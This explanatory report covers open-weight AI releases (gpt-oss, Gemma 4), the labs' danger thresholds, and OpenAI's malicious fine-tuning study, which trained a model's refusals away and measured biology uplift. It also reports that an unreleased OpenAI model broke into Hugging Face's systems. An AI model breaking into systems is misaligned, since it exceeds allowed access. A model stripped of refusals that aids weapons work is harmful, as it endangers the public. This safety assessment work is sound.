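# Open-weight releases below danger thresholds: gpt-oss, Gemma and the labs' own safety assessments

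## What is an open-weight release, and why does a danger threshold matter for it?

An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run, copy and change the model. OpenAI released two language models this way in August 2025 under the name gpt-oss. Google DeepMind has released several generations of its Gemma models this way, most recently Gemma 4 in April 2026. Both companies keep their strongest models closed. Both also have a safety framework, a published policy that defines dangerous levels of capability and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches them. The case for releasing gpt-oss and Gemma rests on each company's own finding that its models fall below those levels.

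### Weights, servers and source code

A language model is a very large network of simple arithmetic operations, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what those operations do. The developer sets them through training, which means running huge quantities of text through the network and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until the network predicts text well. Ordinary use doesn't change them, although Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models* describes parameters as settings a model can tweak to generate an output. The developer stores the finished weights in a file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model takes up 60.8 GiB and fits on a single high-end graphics processor, while the smaller one takes up 12.8 GiB and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

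Most people use AI models without downloading the weights. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI runs the model on its servers and sends back only the answer. The same is true for programmers who build on a closed model through an API (a connection that lets one program call another). The company can log, filter or slow down requests, or close the account. With open weights, users can run the model wherever they like. OpenAI does not offer gpt-oss through its API or in ChatGPT. Google hosts the two largest Gemma 4 models on its own developer site and also publishes their weights.

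An open-weight release provides less than a fully open-source one, which would also include the training data and the code needed to rebuild the model. When OpenAI addresses whether gpt-oss is "open source" on its help page, it calls the models "open models" or "open-weight" and says some of the surrounding tooling may stay proprietary. It describes the training data only as trillions of tokens (word fragments) of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Outsiders can test the finished model, but they can't directly verify OpenAI's report that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training text. They have to trust the report or guess from the model's answers.

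### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Because it adjusts the published weights instead of starting over, it takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original training. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b, or about 240 years on a single chip. Google tells developers in *Gemma 4*, its launch announcement, that they can adapt the new models on a gaming graphics card.

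Most fine-tuning is harmless and much of it is useful. The research institute INSAIT turned Gemma into a Bulgarian-first language model, and Google worked with Yale University on a cell biology version that they used to look for new routes to cancer therapy. OpenAI fine-tuned its own gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, which sorts online content using a written policy the user supplies. When OpenAI announced Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal data, it reported that fine-tuning on even a small amount of data raised the model's score on a specialised task from 54% to 96%. That result is weak evidence of how quickly a model could learn something as involved as weapons work, because the task is narrow, but it shows why the model a developer publishes may be quite different from the one someone ends up using.

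### What the developer gives up

An open-weight release is permanent. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can patch the model or switch it off. With an open model, it can publish a better version but cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded. Google counted more than 400 million Gemma downloads and over 100,000 modified variants by April 2026, and Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, announced the billionth download on 20 August. Downloads don't equal users, since one automated system may fetch the same file many times, but even a handful of private copies would make a model impossible to recall. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that it cannot add protections or revoke anyone's access after release.

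The developer also can't monitor what people do with the model. OpenAI does not receive the data that users send to copies of gpt-oss on their own machines, unless they choose to share it. Anyone who sees a violation of OpenAI's policies can report it through a web form, but this is a weak substitute for the monitoring OpenAI runs on its closed products. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that in biology, for instance, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant conversations and a slower reasoning model reviews them. In some launches, safety reasoning of this kind used as much as 16% of the total computing power. The released weights don't include this monitoring. A company that hosts gpt-oss for others can build its own version, and OpenAI advises some developers to do so, but a person who wants to use the model for harm has no reason to add monitoring.

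OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of requests, including requests for illicit advice, but anyone who can change a model's weights can train its refusals away. OpenAI expects that determined attackers could do this to gpt-oss. Testing how often a model refuses as published therefore provides evidence about ordinary users but very weak evidence about malicious ones. In the Gemma 4 model card, Google DeepMind reports minimal violations of its content policies in tests it ran without separate safety filters. This is good news for a school or a bank that wants to use Gemma, but it doesn't show what someone could get out of the model after retraining it. OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data. Unlike refusal training, filtering is meant to keep certain knowledge out of the model, so an attacker has to put that knowledge back.

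### Thresholds, and two ways to count risk

Models get better at chemistry or hacking gradually. A capability threshold is a set level of ability that triggers consequences when a model reaches it. The most relevant threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, is High capability, which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI applies the same label to cyberattack and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's counterpart is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

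If a closed model crosses a danger threshold, the company can add safeguards and may still sell it. OpenAI restated the principle in an essay around ChatGPT's fourth anniversary in late 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the essay says developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they move past each successive capability threshold. The essay is about AI progress in general rather than open weights, where the principle is much harder to apply. Account bans, usage logs and classifiers all depend on the company's servers, and people who download the weights can remove the model's refusals. Because few safeguards can be added to an open-weight model that crosses the threshold, the sensible response is usually not to publish it. The threshold therefore matters more than it does for a closed model, and an error in measuring whether a model has crossed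 it is harder to correct.

Whether a model crosses a danger threshold depends on its absolute risk, which is all the risk it poses regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the part that its release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Suppose a hardware shop is deciding whether to stock bolt cutters. The absolute risk is every bicycle theft committed with cutters from that shop. If the shop next door already sells the same cutters, most of those thefts would happen anyway, and the marginal risk is the few that would not, such as thefts by someone who arrived after the neighbour had closed or found its price too high. If the new shop's cutters can cut a thicker chain than any others in town, the marginal risk rises sharply.

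OpenAI asked both kinds of question about gpt-oss-120b. It asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattack, and concluded that an attacker could not. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. It concluded that the release would not, because on most of OpenAI's tests at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss-120b, even to a copy that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be dangerous.

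Marginal risk depends on what other developers have already published, so it changes as they release new models. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled a very large model called Kimi K3 and planned to publish its full weights within days (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A release like that lowers the marginal risk of the next comparable model without changing what that model can do. People who care mostly about marginal risk will see no point in withholding a model when an equally capable one is free to download. Others worry that every developer can justify a release by pointing to the one before it.

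### The models

In April 2025 OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, promised a "very capable" open language model, the company's first since GPT-2, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Lightcap's reasons were that customers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. The larger one came close to o4-mini, one of the company's closed reasoning models, on OpenAI's general benchmarks.

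The models OpenAI has published since are narrower. It released the two gpt-oss-safeguard models on 29 October 2025, and its model card for Privacy Filter is dated 22 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). By that April it also listed circuit-sparsity, a small model with 0.4 billion parameters, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, alongside older open models for speech recognition and images.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes Gemma as a collection of lightweight open models that share their technology with Gemini, the company's closed flagship line. *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) announced the fourth generation, which came in four sizes, on 2 April 2026. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a fifth size, meant for laptops, on 3 June.

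| Model | Released | Total parameters | Parameters in use per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 29 October 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 29 October 2025 | 21 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 April 2026 | 5.1 billion | 2.3 billion ("effective") |
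| Gemma 4 E4B | 2 April 2026 | 8 billion | 4.5 billion ("effective") |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 2 April 2026 | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 April 2026 | 30.7 billion | all |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 22 April 2026 | 1.5 billion | 0.05 billion |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3 June 2026 | 11.95 billion | all |

The last column differs from the total mainly because several of these models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b contains 128 small sub-networks, and a router selects four of them for each token, so running the model takes much less compute than its size suggests. The "effective" counts for the two smallest Gemma models leave out large lookup tables.

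A model's size is a poor guide to its ability. Gemma 4 31B is only slightly bigger than the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters, but Google DeepMind reports that it scored 89.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 20.8% for the Gemma 3 model, and 84.3% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 42.4%. Part of the gap comes from a step-by-step reasoning mode that the Gemma 3 model did not use in the comparison. Even so, a finding that one generation is below a danger threshold is very little evidence that the next one will be.

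No newer open-weight models from either company had been found by December 2026, though small research models are easy to miss. OpenAI's list of releases between 9 July and 4 November 2026 has nine items, including several closed GPT models and an image generator, but no open-weight model.

### From "below the threshold" to "safe to release"

The argument for these releases is that tests show the model falls below the level at which the developer's framework requires extra safeguards, so the developer may publish it even though it can't add safeguards afterwards. OpenAI makes this argument explicitly for gpt-oss. Google DeepMind says in its Gemma 4 model card that the models undergo the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini. This is slightly less reassuring for Gemma because its weights, unlike Gemini's, leave Google's servers. OpenAI says that tests of an open model should cover the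 ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it.

A model below the danger threshold is safe to release only if three assumptions hold. The threshold has to be low enough that any harm a model below it can do is tolerable. The tests have to find the most that anyone could get out of the model, not just the most the testers got. And because released weights can't be recalled, the result has to stay true for years as fine-tuning methods and the tools around the model improve.

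Conditional openness is the policy of releasing a model's weights only while the model stays below a stated danger threshold. The gpt-oss and Gemma releases can be read as evidence that this policy works, or as evidence only that labs accept their own assessments. On the first reading, the companies tested hard, the models passed, and a model that failed would not have been released. On the second, the company that wanted to publish also wrote the threshold, designed the test and judged the result, and it might have found a way to publish whatever the results were. A successful release fits both readings equally well. Telling them apart requires knowing whether outsiders could check the tests, whether anything learned since has contradicted them, and whether a threshold has ever kept a model's weights from being published.

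## What do the labs' safety frameworks say about releasing weights?

Neither OpenAI's nor Google's safety framework outright forbids publishing the weights of a dangerous model. OpenAI's framework mentions weight releases only briefly, mainly as a reason to test a model more rigorously, but it requires safeguards for High capability models that are very hard to provide once the weights are public. Google's framework explicitly allows the company to publish the weights of a model that has reached a danger level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Under both frameworks, a model below every danger level needs no extra safeguards, and the company itself decides whether its model is below them.

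### Which version of OpenAI's framework applies

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025, so it applied when OpenAI released gpt-oss that August. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach on 28 May 2026, when it published a companion document on how its practices meet new legal requirements.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds and most of the text dated from 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra,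 might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

Version 2 seems to have stayed in force while OpenAI worked on the new version. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2. It gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra apparently reached that level before the update.

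### High and Critical capability

OpenAI tracks three categories of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a category if the potential harm is plausible, measurable and severe, was not possible with the tools of about 2021, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

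High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Category | High capability | Critical capability |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
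| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

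If a model reaches High capability in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must secure the model during development and have safeguards against misuse in place before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them.

A model below High can still do harm, and the assessment leaves much of the possible harm unmeasured. OpenAI says other parts of its safety work deal with harms too small to count as severe. For its closed products, though, that work includes monitoring, which users of a downloaded model can avoid. The framework also has no High level for persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in version 2, or for nuclear and radiological weapons, which it moved to a list of subjects for further research.

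OpenAI's companion document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. But the middle of its three biology tiers is worded almost the same as High capability in the Preparedness Framework, so the same level of capability triggers safeguards under both.

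### Who decides whether a model is High

OpenAI begins with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. These are proxy evaluations, harmless tests whose scores stand in for a dangerous ability. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance. This is a score suggesting that a model may have reached High or Critical. The framework does not list these threshold scores. Staff write up the test results for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders.

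If the model stays below the indicative thresholds, the SAG may conclude that it is below High and recommend no further action. The SAG can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside specialists. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were.

There is good reason to allow judgment here, because a model might do well on a biology quiz by memorising the answers and still fail to help anyone in a laboratory. But the SAG can also use its judgment to explain away a worrying score, and an outsider could not work out the verdict even with every score. OpenAI reports in the companion document that it has leaned towards caution, treating some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

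The SAG makes recommendations, and the CEO or the CEO's designee decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair, and may decide without the SAG's participation and accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. These powers are a check on the CEO but not an independent check on OpenAI. The SAG may seek outside opinions, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

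### Open weights in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI mentions releasing weights in three places in its framework. It lists a weight release among the changes that can make an earlier assessment out of date, so a model that was safe enough for ChatGPT may need a new assessment before anyone can download it. It also says its tests should match the access attackers will have, such as fine-tuning when it plans to release a model's weights. This is the framework's basis for malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which the tester trains a model to be as dangerous as possible. Finally, in a table of possible safeguards, OpenAI includes releasing weights among the forms of access it could grant to only some users.

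OpenAI doesn't say in any of these places what it would do with the weights of a High model, but its general rules come close to an answer. To show that malicious users can't cause severe harm with such a model, OpenAI can argue that they can't get the dangerous ability out of it, that monitoring will catch them in time, that only trustworthy people have access, or some combination of these. If the weights are public, only the first argument is available, and refusal training can't support it. Filtering the training data, which OpenAI lists as a possible safeguard, might support it.

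OpenAI also requires strong security for High models in all three categories, including strict limits on who can access them. Publishing a model's weights would be hard to reconcile with guarding them this closely during development. High capability is therefore close to a ban on open weights, although OpenAI has never written such a ban and its leadership could decide otherwise.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post that appeared after OpenAI published version 2, criticised the safeguard rules for not stating a level of assurance and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism seems right for High models. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which one executive might take to mean a 1% chance of failure and another 10%. The criticism matters less for models below High, which OpenAI says include gpt-oss, because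 the framework requires no safeguards for them. For these models, everything depends on whether OpenAI is right that they are below High.

OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full capabilities, as a lower bound on what people may later achieve with the model. It plans to watch for better techniques and reassess models as needed. This caveat about testing is more troubling for open weights, because if OpenAI found that gpt-oss had reached High after all, it could do little more than warn people.

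OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model it makes by fine-tuning or compressing one it has already found to be below High, unless there is reason to think the new model's abilities have increased significantly. This rule seems to cover gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning gpt-oss. One below-threshold assessment can therefore support several releases.

### What OpenAI may do when others release first

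OpenAI defines High capability in biology by comparison with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. A High model stays High even if another company publishes an equally capable one, so in this sense the threshold measures absolute risk.

The safeguards OpenAI requires can depend on what other developers have released, however. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI also says that it may adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first find that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

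These conditions are demanding for a closed model, and it is unclear how they would apply to an open one. If another company published the weights of a High model with only refusal training, OpenAI could presumably publish a High model that also had filtered training data, since this would be slightly more protective. It would still have to show that overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased, which would be difficult if its model were any better than its rival's. OpenAI did not rely on this exception for gpt-oss, because it found the model was below High.

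### Google's two kinds of level

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 April 2026. The first four Gemma 4 models came out two weeks earlier, under version 3.0 of September 2025, and Gemma 4 12B followed in June under version 3.1.

Google sets a Critical Capability Level (CCL) by working out how a model could lead to severe harm and finding the minimum set of abilities it would need. It has CCLs for misuse in three fields:

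- **CBRN** (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons): the model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add to expected harm at a severe scale.
- **Cyber**: the model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to do the same.
- **Harmful manipulation**: the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google calls this level exploratory.

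Google has two further CCLs for AI research. A model reaches the first if it has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the second if it can replace, at about the same cost, any team at Google that works on improving AI.

In version 3.1 Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for significant harm that falls short of severe. A model reaches the CBRN TCL if its uplift creates a material risk of attacks on this scale. It reaches the other TCL if it has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google has no TCL for cyber or manipulation. The CBRN TCL partly fills a gap that remains in OpenAI's framework, since Google now has to consider attacks that would be terrible without killing thousands of people. But Google doesn't quantify "significant" or "severe", so outsiders can't tell exactly where either begins.

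Like OpenAI, Google measures misuse against an old baseline. Google's is a world without generative AI, so a rival's release doesn't change whether a Google model has reached a level.

Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the CCLs, to warn it that a model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close the model is to the CCL and prepares a response. If Google decides that the model is still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original test turned out to be too easy, but it also means that reaching an alert threshold doesn't commit Google to any particular safeguard.

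### The lighter check for models like Gemma

Google does a full critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, except for some small, low-risk releases. The assessment centres on "early warning evaluations", which test for specific dangerous abilities. But Google defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities are near or above those of its other models. Gemma is less powerful than Gemini, so a Gemma model may well not count as a frontier model.

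For models that are not on the frontier, Google says it "may" use a material capability change assessment to decide whether they need the full assessment. This lighter check covers factors such as a model's origin, size and general benchmark scores. Google may add short versions of the dangerous-capability tests. If the check raises no concern, the framework doesn't call for anything more.

This is a reasonable way to save effort on a small closed model that is clearly weaker than one Google has already tested, but it is less reasonable for open weights. A general benchmark score measures a model only as published, and someone who downloads the model can train it further on the subject the benchmark left out. Google says it tries to account for tools, extra computing power and "other augmentations" in its early warning evaluations, which could include fine-tuning. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't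 specifically call for fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. Google may do more for Gemma than the framework requires.

### Google's acceptance rule, step by step

Google considers a model that reaches no TCL or CCL acceptable for further development and deployment, because it shouldn't have the abilities to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. The same rule applies whether Google keeps the weights on its servers or publishes them, so it can release a below-threshold Gemma model right away.

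If Google found that a new Gemma model had reached the CBRN CCL, it would have to reduce the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, to an acceptable level before release. The safeguards it lists include refusal training, monitoring, action against accounts and identity checks. To judge the residual risk, Google may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do. Google says its own release likely adds little risk if those models are just as capable and have few safeguards. Because the model had reached a CCL, Google would also need a safety case, a structured argument that the severe risk is acceptable.

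Google would then have to deal separately with security. For misuse CCLs, it recommends protection against theft by insiders and by well-resourced groups that don't work for a state. A model that anyone can download can't meet this standard, but Google can satisfy the rule in two other ways. It can judge that its security is adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. Taken literally, this would allow Google to apply no security at all if a similar model were already free to download. Or Google can judge that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

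This open-weights clause exempts a model only from the security requirement. Google would still have to show that the residual risk was acceptable, and its framework acknowledges elsewhere that releasing weights may allow people to remove any safeguards. The most plausible argument left would be that the marginal risk is low because other developers have released something similar. A company could use much the same argument to meet both requirements.

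Google repeats the clause for both of its AI research CCLs, as well as for weapons and hacking. One of these research CCLs covers a model that could replace Google's own research teams. For that CCL, it recommends exceptional security and says that unrestricted access could be catastrophic without effective defences. Google seems very unlikely to publish the weights of such a model, but the text permits an argument for doing so.

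### A trigger for judgment

If a safety framework sets a danger threshold for releasing weights but allows exceptions when a release is important enough, the threshold still makes somebody stop and think before releasing a model above it. But nobody can predict from the framework alone which models will be released, especially if the person who grants exceptions works for the lab.

When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google must assess the residual risk, and what it calls "the appropriate governance function" must find that risk acceptable before release. Google's framework doesn't identify this body or explain how to weigh benefits against risks, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with government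 authorities. It doesn't promise to tell the public how it reached a decision under the open-weights clause.

This flexibility has some merit. Google set its levels when the science of measuring AI risk was young, and a strict ban might block the release of a model that would help defenders fix software much more than it would help attackers. If an equally capable model were already public, a ban might also deprive researchers of a useful tool while preventing very little harm. These are good reasons to allow exceptions, but weaker reasons to let the company that wants to publish decide alone when one applies, since it gets part of the benefit while other people bear most of the risk.

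Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which OpenAI credits as a partial source for its five tracking criteria, was closer to a ban in its February 2025 version. Meta wrote that it would not release a model that gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and that it would stop developing one that uniquely enabled such an attack. Meta could still release a model once it judged that safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level.

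| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High or Critical capability | A TCL or CCL |
| Decision-maker | The CEO or a designee, advised by the SAG; the board can reverse the decision | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Treatment of open weights | Calls for tests that include fine-tuning; no explicit rule for a High model, but the required safeguards are very hard to provide | No special rule below the levels; an explicit clause allows release above them |
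| Room for exceptions | May adjust safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without them, subject to conditions; leadership may accept residual risk | May waive the security requirement if benefits outweigh risks; residual risk must still be acceptable, and other public models count in judging it |

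## How did OpenAI test whether gpt-oss could be made dangerous?

OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, once for biology and once for hacking, and then tested the results. They call this retraining malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The biology version did much better than the original on some tests, mainly because it no longer refused and could search the web. On most of OpenAI's tests it still scored below o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below High capability. The hacking version was hardly better than the original. OpenAI's researchers published the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) on 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the models. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

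### The model as released

OpenAI first tested gpt-oss as ordinary users would get it. On an older set of requests that OpenAI's policies forbid answering, gpt-oss-120b stayed within policy at least 96.7% of the time in every category. Results were more mixed on a newer set of longer, more realistic conversations. The model stayed within policy in 81.7% of conversations about violent wrongdoing and 69.2% of those about non-violent wrongdoing, compared with 84.5% and 65.8% for o4-mini, the closed model it most resembles. Known jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, rarely worked on either model.

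gpt-oss-120b was weaker at obeying the company that hosts it. A host can give the model standing instructions that are supposed to outrank whatever a user types. In one test users tried to hijack the model against those instructions, and gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of the time, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. It also made things up often. Without web access, it answered 16.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly and 78.2% incorrectly, which OpenAI puts down to small models knowing less about the world. On the other hand, it scored 57.6% on a test of realistic health conversations, close to o3's 59.8%, and a clinic could run it without sending patient data anywhere.

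OpenAI also ran its standard tests for dangerous abilities on gpt-oss-120b. The released model stayed below the indicative thresholds for High capability in all three categories OpenAI tracks.

Gryphon Free Response, one of OpenAI's biology tests, requires long written answers about making biological weapons. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained the refusals away, it scored far above OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Testing only the released model would therefore have made it seem harmless on this subject.

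### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Developers of earlier open models, including Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what a determined person could get out of gpt-oss by retraining it. They considered two kinds of attack. An attacker could train the model to stop refusing, as people have done with many open models whose "uncensored" versions are free to download. An attacker could also train the model to be better at a dangerous subject. Someone might even do this by accident, since training a model in ordinary biology or network defence may also make it better at weapons or hacking.

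OpenAI imagined an attacker who is technically skilled, has good infrastructure for training models, can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit makes sense because anyone who could would have little need for OpenAI's model.

It makes sense to consider such a capable attacker even though High capability in biology is about helping novices, because a novice who could never retrain the model could download a copy from someone who had. The researchers also note that a novice probably couldn't have put together some of their training data, so their results should help set an upper bound on what a novice could achieve alone.

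The researchers did most of the retraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They used the training system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models and set gpt-oss to its highest level of reasoning effort. Because gpt-oss had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, they expected gains in particular subjects rather than a large general improvement.

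OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. With only mild adjustment of the training settings, the refusal rate fell to nearly 0%. The model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This matters because removing refusals would help an attacker much less if it also made the model less capable.

The researchers retrained only the larger model, starting from a near-final version, so their scores differ slightly from those in OpenAI's model card. They did not release the dangerous versions and described their methods only in outline to avoid helping attackers. That seems like the right choice, but it means nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment exactly.

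### Training for biology

Biology was the field in which OpenAI had most reason to worry. It had just started treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, while its models were still well below High in the other two categories. The researchers put together five kinds of training data:

- published sets of biology and chemistry questions, including some that other researchers had written to measure hazardous knowledge;
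- OpenAI's internal biology and chemistry sets, including one about tacit knowledge that it made with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work;
- laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments) into which o3 had inserted mistakes for the model to find;
- web research tasks that OpenAI had used to train its Deep Research product;
- the unsafe requests from the refusal training.

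OpenAI's researchers made the faulty protocols because their first experiments showed that the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. They included the web research because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. During training, the model learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found.

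### The four biology tests

OpenAI's four main biology tests are proxy evaluations, and most of their questions are harmless in themselves.

**ProtocolQA** has 108 questions. Each contains a published protocol with a glaring mistake and a description of what went wrong in the laboratory, and the test-taker must propose a fix. The original test was multiple choice, and OpenAI made it harder by requiring short written answers. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took it and had a median score of 42%, but OpenAI's main expert baseline is 54%. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while OpenAI's model card calls it a consensus score.

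**Tacit Knowledge** is a multiple-choice test of things that scientists usually learn from colleagues or by doing the work. The expert baseline of 80% is the score for the experts' most common answer to each question, while an individual expert at the 80th percentile scores 63%.

**Gryphon Free Response** covers the whole process of making a biological weapon. A language model grades the answers against detailed marking schemes. The expert baseline of 20% is approximate.

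OpenAI added a new test, TroubleshootingBench, after outside reviewers commented on its methods. Scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols that they had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, then wrote three questions about mistakes someone might make while following each one. These protocols are unlikely to have been in a model's training data, whereas ProtocolQA's published protocols may have been. OpenAI kept 52 protocols. Twelve other experts answered one question on each, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

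The paper presents its scores as bar charts. The model scores below come from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an online summary that lists the values from those charts. All figures are percentages.

| | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting­Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b before retraining | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
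| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |

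Most of the improvement came from the simplest steps. Removing refusals accounted for most of the rise on Gryphon Free Response, and browsing accounted for nearly all of the rise on Tacit Knowledge. The specialised biology data added 4.6 points on Gryphon Free Response and less than 3 on each of the other tests. This is mildly reassuring about what an expert attacker could add, but it also means that a less expert attacker wouldn't need rare data to get most of the improvement.

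The model remained poor at fixing protocols. All the retraining raised its ProtocolQA score by 1.7 points, or about two questions out of 108, even though the researchers had built a training set for this skill. The final score was roughly half the expert baseline. This result mattered a great deal because, according to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 hadn't already beaten the experts.

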